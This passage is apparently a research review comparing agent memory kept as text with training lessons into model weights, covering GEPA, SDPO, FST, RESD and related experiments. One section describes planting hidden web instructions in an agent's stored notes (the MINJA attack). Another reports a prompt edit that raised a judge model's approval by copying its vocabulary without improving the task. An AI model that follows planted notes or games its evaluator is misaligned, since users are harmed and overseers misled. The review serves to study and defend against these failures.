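Xu, Dai and Zhang argue that a model with stored notes has not learned anything, like a person who has to consult a diary to use the lessons written in it. The model starts every session with the same weights, so without the notes it is as capable as it was on the first day. They call this the frozen novice problem.

Their main argument is mathematical. Suppose an agent has to combine any two of k concepts using a rule that its original training didn't teach. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the agent has stored the correct answers for n of them. If it gets every stored pair right and the others right with a probability of at most a, then

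accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N)a.

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If the model gets every pair with a stored answer right and half of the others, it needs at least 152 stored answers to reach 90% accuracy. With 40 concepts, it needs at least 624 stored answers for 780 pairs. Training could need far fewer examples, because a model that learns the rule can apply it to every pair.

The argument assumes that *a* stays low. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if the model can work out the rule from its context, *a* rises and the advantage of training disappears. Written feedback often states the rule outright. "Don't include *n*" applies to every value of *n*, so the model doesn't need a stored example for each one. The argument is therefore stronger against storing past answers than against storing critiques. Xu and colleagues also did not compare the two routes on a leading model with equal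 computing budgets.

Ding and colleagues argue that an agent benefits from adapting only if someone can identify which update later caused a failure, stop it from influencing the agent and reverse it. Otherwise, the agent's average score may rise while it accumulates errors that nobody can trace. Stored text can meet this standard because people can read it and record where each line came from, but an edit to the weights leaves no record of what it overwrote.

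Their own survey shows that text systems often fall short of this standard. Across 435 works, researchers focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors. Many systems don't check whether a lesson is true before storing it, so one misread failure can become a permanent rule.

The disagreement is smaller than the title *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* suggests. Xu and colleagues consider stored text right for systems in use today, and would keep personal, temporary and fast-changing information in it. They want developers to add a way to train selected lessons into the weights, while recording each lesson's source, saving versions of the model and running tests before each update. Ding and colleagues' standard for reversing updates would apply to that training too.

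### Removing a mistaken or planted lesson

Suppose a developer finds that "Don't include n" applied to only one project, but the model now leaves out n everywhere. The table compares what it takes to fix this.

| | Stored text | Removable adapter | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the lesson | Search the notes and read them | Turn adapters off one at a time and compare the answers | Test the model's behaviour |
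| Edit it | Rewrite the line | Retrain the adapter | Train again and recheck other abilities |
| Withdraw it | Delete the line and anything derived from it | Turn off the adapter, including any other lessons in it | Restore an earlier version, or train against the lesson |
| What can go wrong | Copies survive in summaries or search indexes | Later adapters may depend on it | Later lessons disappear, or the old one is only suppressed |

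Text is the easiest to inspect, but deleting a line may not remove the lesson. Ding and colleagues describe systems that delete the original note but leave its content in summaries, linked notes and the numerical representations used for search. A playbook that records where each item came from makes these copies easier to find.

A lesson trained into a model's full weights has no line of text that developers can find and edit. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) asks, "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?" It says that because such memories are hard to audit, delete and update, most agents in use rely on stores that people can inspect. Developers can test the model's behavior, for example by asking it for the numbers from 1 to n, but if a lesson takes effect only in rare situations, they may never test the right one.

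Restoring a saved version of the model from before the training removes the lesson completely. It also removes everything the model learned afterwards, so developers must teach it the later lessons again. They need a record of which feedback went into which training run, or they won't know how far back to go.

Training against a lesson avoids restoring an old version of the model, but it can be imprecise. *Cortex* trained models to refuse questions about particular people and things. On GPT-OSS-20B, the training was nearly as effective as an instruction to refuse, but the model kept only 76–83% of its performance on other questions. Across three models, scores on related questions fell by roughly 9 to 20 points, while accuracy on a general reasoning test fell by at most 3.3 points. According to the paper, a refusal doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

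An adapter is a compromise between keeping feedback in context and training it into the main weights. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that adapters can be updated separately and reversed in a controlled way without distorting the whole model, although how well they work depends on how well they connect with the model's existing knowledge. Turning an adapter off restores the old behaviour exactly, provided that nobody has merged it into the main weights. But if an adapter contains 30 lessons and one is wrong, turning it off removes all 30. Training one adapter per lesson, as *Cortex* did with its 50 facts, makes it possible to turn off a single lesson. However, each of those adapters was trained with the earlier ones in place, so removing the seventh could disturb the 43 that followed.

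Attackers can also plant lessons deliberately. A web page might contain hidden instructions that an agent saves as a note and follows in later sessions. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that planted instructions successfully 98.2% of the time. They estimate the risk of at least one planted note after N interactions with outside content as

1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance that any one interaction plants a note. If p is one in 1,000, the risk reaches 63% after 1,000 interactions. The formula assumes that p stays the same and that nobody detects or deletes anything.

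Feedback kept as text is easier to attack, because a planted note has to pass another step before it reaches the weights, and developers may catch it there. If they miss it, though, the lesson can affect everyone who uses that version of the model and is harder to remove than text. Xu and colleagues don't rank either route as safer overall.

### When training costs less than rereading

Stored text costs money each time the model reads it, while most of the cost of training comes at the start. Training breaks even after

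number of requests = training cost / extra context cost per request.

In an invented example, a 4,000-token playbook adds $0.002 to each request if the model's provider charges $0.50 per million tokens read. Spending $200 on training to replace the playbook would then pay for itself after 100,000 requests. That would take ten days for a company with 10,000 requests a day and almost 14 years for a person who makes 20 a day.

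Shortening the text raises the break-even point. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, a method that also puts worked examples in the prompt. If a developer shortened the playbook by that factor, training would break even after 920,000 requests. Many providers also charge less for text repeated at the start of every request. If the original playbook were charged at a tenth of the normal price, training would break even after a million requests.

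The training cost should include more than the computing time for one run. Xu and colleagues include testing, storage and the ability to restore old versions in the cost of training, and indexing and repeated reasoning in the cost of stored text. If the lessons change every month and each change requires $200 of training, the company needs 100,000 requests a month to break even. When the company replaces the model, it can move the playbook to the new one but has to pay for the training again.

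Accuracy can matter more than either cost. If removing the playbook saves $0.002 per request but causes one extra mistake in every 500 requests, and each mistake costs $1 to fix, the mistakes cancel the saving and the training never pays for itself.

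## Which learns more from the same attempts, and does using both help?

Whether feedback goes into a prompt or the weights, the model must first make attempts to produce it. Each attempt may involve running slow software or paying for a tool, so a method that needs 500 attempts can be practical where one that needs 20,000 is not.

### Editing prompts against training on scores

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GEPA edited the prompts without changing the weights, while GRPO trained the weights with 24,000 rollouts per task. The table shows test scores and the number of rollouts GEPA used.

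| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions spanning several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
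| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average was about 6 points higher than GRPO's. On IFBench, GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts, while GRPO used 35 times as many. Most of GEPA's rollouts only tested candidate prompts on validation problems. It reached its best result on each task after between 79 and 737 attempts on training problems.

GEPA's lead comes mainly from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks it was ahead by only 0.7 points on average, and GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME. In both HotpotQA and HoVer, the model writes search queries to find Wikipedia articles, and GEPA's feedback listed the relevant articles that the model had not yet found. GRPO received only a score, so the comparison can't show whether GEPA did better because it stored its lessons as text or because it had better feedback.

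*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates three possible explanations for results like these: better feedback, a more efficient search, and behaviour that only one method can reach. Wahi notes that other studies have found weight training to be better on some tasks. A score can also rise quickly without the system improving at the task. In one of Wahi's examples, a prompt edit raised a judge model's approval of the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

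The ranking also depends on how long the training lasts. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, trained Qwen3-8B for much longer. On CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of Python functions, a GEPA prompt raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 41.4%. On HoVer-hard, a difficult set of fact-checking claims, accuracy rose from 2.6% to 10.1% with the GEPA prompt and to 19.7% with reinforcement learning. But the CodeIO training used about 280,000 rollouts (1,100 steps of 256 each), while GRPO used 24,000 in the earlier comparison. The tasks and training recipes differ, but together the two papers suggest that prompt editing improves accuracy faster at first and that weight training can improve it further if it is practical to run many more attempts.

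### The same feedback as text or as training

SDPO's developers ran a more even comparison, in which both routes received the same feedback. They chose contest problems from LiveCodeBench that Qwen3-8B rarely solves, and let each method keep trying a single problem until a program passed all the tests. After a failure, the model could continue in one of three ways:

- With plain resampling, it starts again and ignores the feedback.
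- With feedback in context, its prompt includes as many of the latest test results and error messages as fit.
- With SDPO, it makes 16 attempts, training updates the weights using the feedback on them, and the history stays out of the prompt.

The table shows how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts, averaged over several runs per problem. A batch of 64 unaided attempts contained a success less than half of the time on the "hard" problems and less than 3% of the time on the "very hard" ones.

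| Method | 9 very hard problems | 19 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Feedback in context | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |

SDPO was also faster, reaching a 22% chance of solving a very hard problem with about a third as many attempts as either alternative. It solved one problem that neither of the others did, first succeeding after 321 attempts, or about 20 updates. GRPO could not have learned from the failures before that first success.

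SDPO worked here even though the feedback helped so little in context. With one round of feedback in its prompt, the untrained self-teacher never solved 78% of these problems. But SDPO's teacher only has to assign lower probability to the student's mistakes, and small corrections can add up over many updates.

Keeping the feedback in context did slightly worse than ignoring it. One reason may be that the context window filled up after roughly 1,000 attempts on the very hard problems, after which each new error message replaced an old one. The feedback was also in a poor form, because the model never wrote reflections or built a playbook from the hundreds of error messages. Shinn and colleagues had found that adding a short reflection to the raw record of an attempt helps. The result favours SDPO over a sliding window of raw feedback, but well-edited notes might have done better.

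The sample is small too. Each very hard problem is worth 11 percentage points, so SDPO leads resampling by about one problem and feedback in context by fewer than two. The test includes only problems that at least one method had solved, so the percentages overstate how often each method would solve problems this hard. A larger model might also make better use of a long list of errors. The test covers only retries of a single problem, not new tasks.

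### Alternating between prompts and weights

Developers don't have to choose one route. BetterTogether, a 2024 method by Soylu, Potts and Khattab, alternated prompt optimization with supervised fine-tuning. As Tiwari and colleagues point out, its prompt optimizers did not use written feedback. Their own method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), does. They call the prompts "fast weights" because an edit takes effect at once, and the model's actual weights "slow weights". Each cycle has four steps:

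1. The software fetches the next six batches of training problems.
2. GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts on these problems, using the model with its current weights. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, reads the attempts and feedback and proposes small edits.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the weights six times on the same batches. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts, and training favours those that score above the average of all eight.
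4. The cycle starts again with the new weights and the latest prompts.

The third step uses only scores, so written feedback affects the weights indirectly, by producing prompts that lead to more successful attempts. This matters most when success is rare. In one experiment, the model had to find a path through a network of 500 possible points, and the untrained model solved none of 50 problems in 16 tries each. With reinforcement learning alone, the score stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With FST, it began to rise at around step 50, because GEPA used feedback on where a path had gone wrong to write a prompt that helped the model solve a few problems. Reinforcement learning could then make successful attempts like those more likely.

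The prompts grew into long checklists of past mistakes. The maths prompt, for instance, tells the model to try a phrase such as "houses between" on a small example to avoid an off-by-one error, similar to the one in the `range` function.

The table compares FST with reinforcement learning alone on Qwen3-8B. For maths, the model was a version that Tiwari and colleagues had fine-tuned. The second column shows how many times fewer training steps FST needed to match the best score from reinforcement learning alone. The third column includes the extra attempts GEPA makes.

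| Task | Fewer steps | Fewer rollouts in total | Fitted ceiling, RL alone | Fitted ceiling, FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 3.0 times | 51% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Maths | 1.4 times | 16% | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times | 51% | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The ceilings are estimates of where accuracy would level off if training continued. Tiwari and colleagues fitted each run to the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

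where C is the amount of training, R₀ the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C_mid the point halfway up and B the steepness.

The fitted ceilings exaggerate FST's advantage on HoVer-hard. Reinforcement learning's best score there was 19.7%, already above its fitted ceiling of 17.3%, and FST's best was 22.9%, so the measured gap is about 3 points rather than nearly 8. On CodeIO, reinforcement learning scored 41.4% after 1,100 steps and FST scored 43.7%. With the larger Qwen3-32B on HoVer-hard, the best scores were 21.0% and 22.3%, and FST matched reinforcement learning's best in half as many steps. FST therefore learns much faster, but its final accuracy is only slightly higher.

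FST also reduces total time by less than it reduces the number of steps. On CodeIO, it needed a third as many steps, but each step took 329 seconds instead of 163, so the total time fell by only about a third. On HoVer-hard, reusing GEPA's attempts for reinforcement learning cut the time per step by 29% without lowering accuracy.

Optimizing the prompt once and then training the weights did not produce the same benefit. This approach reached 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, almost the same as reinforcement learning without an optimized prompt. Training seems to have taught the model what was already in the prompt. Giving GEPA as many attempts as it gets in a full FST run didn't help either. The benefit depended on revising the prompts as the weights changed. When Tiwari and colleagues revised them every 48 steps instead of every six, accuracy on CodeIO fell from 42.8% to 39.9%.

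### What FST keeps without its prompts

FST trains the weights with an optimized prompt always in the context, so its loss doesn't reward the model for doing well without one. Tiwari and colleagues tested each set of weights with and without an optimized prompt. The CodeIO scores are from about 650 steps into training.

| Weights | Prompt | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Original | 38.1% | 16.4% |
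| Reinforcement learning | Optimized after training | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| FST | Original | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| FST | Evolved during training | 43.1% | 21.2% |

With the prompt removed, FST falls well behind ordinary reinforcement learning. The weights alone keep about half of its total improvement on HoVer-hard and only about a tenth on CodeIO. On maths, however, the weights produced nearly all of the improvement, probably because the starting model followed instructions poorly and so made little use of the prompts. The weights also need the right prompt. When Tiwari and colleagues gave the FST weights a prompt that GEPA had written for the untrained model, accuracy on HoVer-hard was 17.9%.

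A developer who uses FST therefore has to keep the prompt, because FST doesn't move feedback out of the context. Tiwari and colleagues also tried distilling an evolved prompt into the weights, much as SDPO does with feedback. On HoVer, the student did better than a model that only had the prompt but levelled off well below full FST.

FST's other advantages don't depend on having the prompt at test time. Its weights stay closer to the starting model's, with a KL divergence up to 70% smaller than reinforcement learning alone at the same accuracy, although there was no difference on maths. This is partly expected, because the prompt supplies some of the accuracy and the weights need to change less. FST and reinforcement learning scored about the same on tests from other subjects, which the models took without any GEPA prompt.

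The smaller change also seems to leave the model better able to learn something new. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on maths with reinforcement learning and another with FST, then trained both on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first model's score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. The FST model learned almost as well as a model with no maths training. When the first subject was physics, the difference was smaller, with final scores of 19.9% for the reinforcement learning model and 24.2% for the FST model.

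### Three tasks in a row

Tiwari and colleagues also trained one model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics questions in turn, for 200 steps each. Reinforcement learning alone and FST both learned HoVer. On CodeIO, reinforcement learning alone rose only from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while FST reached 39.8%.

They then tried several remedies for the stall. The table shows CodeIO accuracy at the end of the whole run.

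| Method | CodeIO |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Same, mixing in problems from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| Same, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 20.2% |
| Same, with a GEPA prompt written once at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| FST | 40.6% |

One optimized prompt per task recovered about two thirds of FST's lead, so most of the benefit came from having useful text in the context. Forgetting and drift don't explain the stall well, because neither rehearsing earlier problems nor limiting the change in the weights helped, and every method kept its HoVer accuracy at 44–46%.

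When the order was physics, CodeIO and then HoVer, reinforcement learning again did poorly on CodeIO (23.8% against FST's 37.1%), but it beat FST on HoVer, 49.0% to 45.6%. On a sequence of six simpler puzzles, both methods learned every task, and FST led by an average of 4.5 points. Weight training alone can stall on a sequence of tasks, but it doesn't always.

### Written lessons that only the teacher reads

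FST leaves the developer with a prompt to maintain. Two other methods, both built on SDPO, use a playbook during training and discard it afterwards. Only the self-teacher reads the playbook, so the finished model works without it.

*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in SDPO. SDPO's teacher learns a lot from the student's successful attempts at the same problem, but on a hard task there may not be any. Raw error messages show that an attempt failed, but not which decision caused the failure. In the paper's method, RESD, the model makes one attempt at each problem before an update. If it fails, the model writes a reflection on the likely cause and adds any new lesson to a playbook. The playbook has counters like ACE's, and the software removes lessons that mislead at least as often as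 they help. The teacher then rescores the failed attempt with the reflection, the playbook and any earlier successful answer in its context.

In one example, the model had to write a program that accepts a sequence of coloured symbols if it contains BRBR. Its first program rejected GBRBR because the first symbol was G. The reflection produced a rule to skip symbols outside the pattern. The next program applied this rule too broadly and got stuck in a loop when the sequence ran out. The playbook then recorded two rules, to skip other symbols while any remain and to reject once the sequence is empty. The next attempt passed every test.

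The table shows the share of new problems solved, averaged over four attempts. The first task consists of pattern-matching programs like this one, the next two involve writing code to simulate bouncing objects, and FiNER is the financial labelling task from the ACE experiments. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, or 30 billion for the harder simulations. "With successes" means SDPO also trained on correct attempts.

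| Task | Before training | SDPO | SDPO with successes | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 35.8% |
| Bouncing objects, easy | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Bouncing objects, medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| FiNER | 39.3% | 40.9% | 50.3% | 53.7% |

RESD's large lead on pattern matching shows that the form of feedback can matter a lot when success is rare. On that task, the full method passed 77.0% of individual test cases, compared with 51.4% without reflections and 60.7% without the playbook. On FiNER, where the model already succeeded often, removing either one lowered the score by less than two points. The comparison puts SDPO at a disadvantage, because with one attempt per problem it has no other attempts to learn from. But in a separate FiNER test, SDPO with reflections and a playbook did better with one attempt per problem than plain SDPO did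 with eight.

RESD also learned faster at first than GRPO, which made eight attempts per problem. This comparison counts only attempts at the task, and RESD uses extra computing time to write reflections and edit the playbook. Its progress was also less steady, and its accuracy on the easy simulations began to fall after about 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with RESD and switching to GRPO once the model succeeds often enough for scores to be informative.

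*Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a larger memory. It holds past attempts with their results, the strategies and lessons for each problem, and general habits for similar problems. The model writes the lessons by comparing its successful and failed attempts. At regular intervals, it groups related problems and condenses their lessons into general habits. When the student tries a problem again, the teacher reads what the model learned from earlier attempts as well as the latest feedback.

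Their experiments also compare training to a memory of stored text that is better organized than the sliding window of error messages. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions and LiveCodeBench programming problems.

| Method | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.9% | 27.1% |
| Growing memory in context, weights fixed | 54.0% | 35.9% |
| SDPO without a memory | 74.4% | 47.9% |
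| SDPO with a memory built in advance | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| SDPO with a new memory at each step, then discarded | 75.7% | 48.1% |
| Full method | 77.2% | 51.7% |

Training with SDPO, without any memory, improved science accuracy by 26.5 points, while using the memory as text without training improved it by 6.1 points. This supports the single-problem result, though again the evidence comes from only one small model, here with its thinking mode off. The gap might be smaller for a model that makes better use of its context.

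A memory built in advance lowered science accuracy by 9.4 points compared with no memory. Liu and colleagues attribute this to lessons going out of date, because the model's mistakes change as it learns. FST's prompts also worked less well when GEPA revised them less often. Keeping lessons from one step to the next was most useful for programming, where successes are rarer and finding a pattern that works may take many attempts.

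The full method also kept more variety in the model's answers. With 16 attempts per science question, it found at least one correct answer on 9–14% more questions than SDPO. On materials science, SDPO's answers had become so uniform that taking the best of 16 attempts was no better than taking the most common answer.

The memory can still be useful as text after training. Liu and colleagues took lessons and habits written during Qwen3-8B's training and gave them to Qwen3 models that hadn't been through that training. The models had between 1.7 and 32 billion weights, and all of them improved. With five retrieved entries in its context, the 4-billion-weight model beat the 8-billion-weight model with none. Ye and colleagues had found that lessons from Qwen3-8B could make smaller models worse at maths. The results may conflict because the subjects differ, or because Liu and colleagues retrieve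 only the entries closest to each question.
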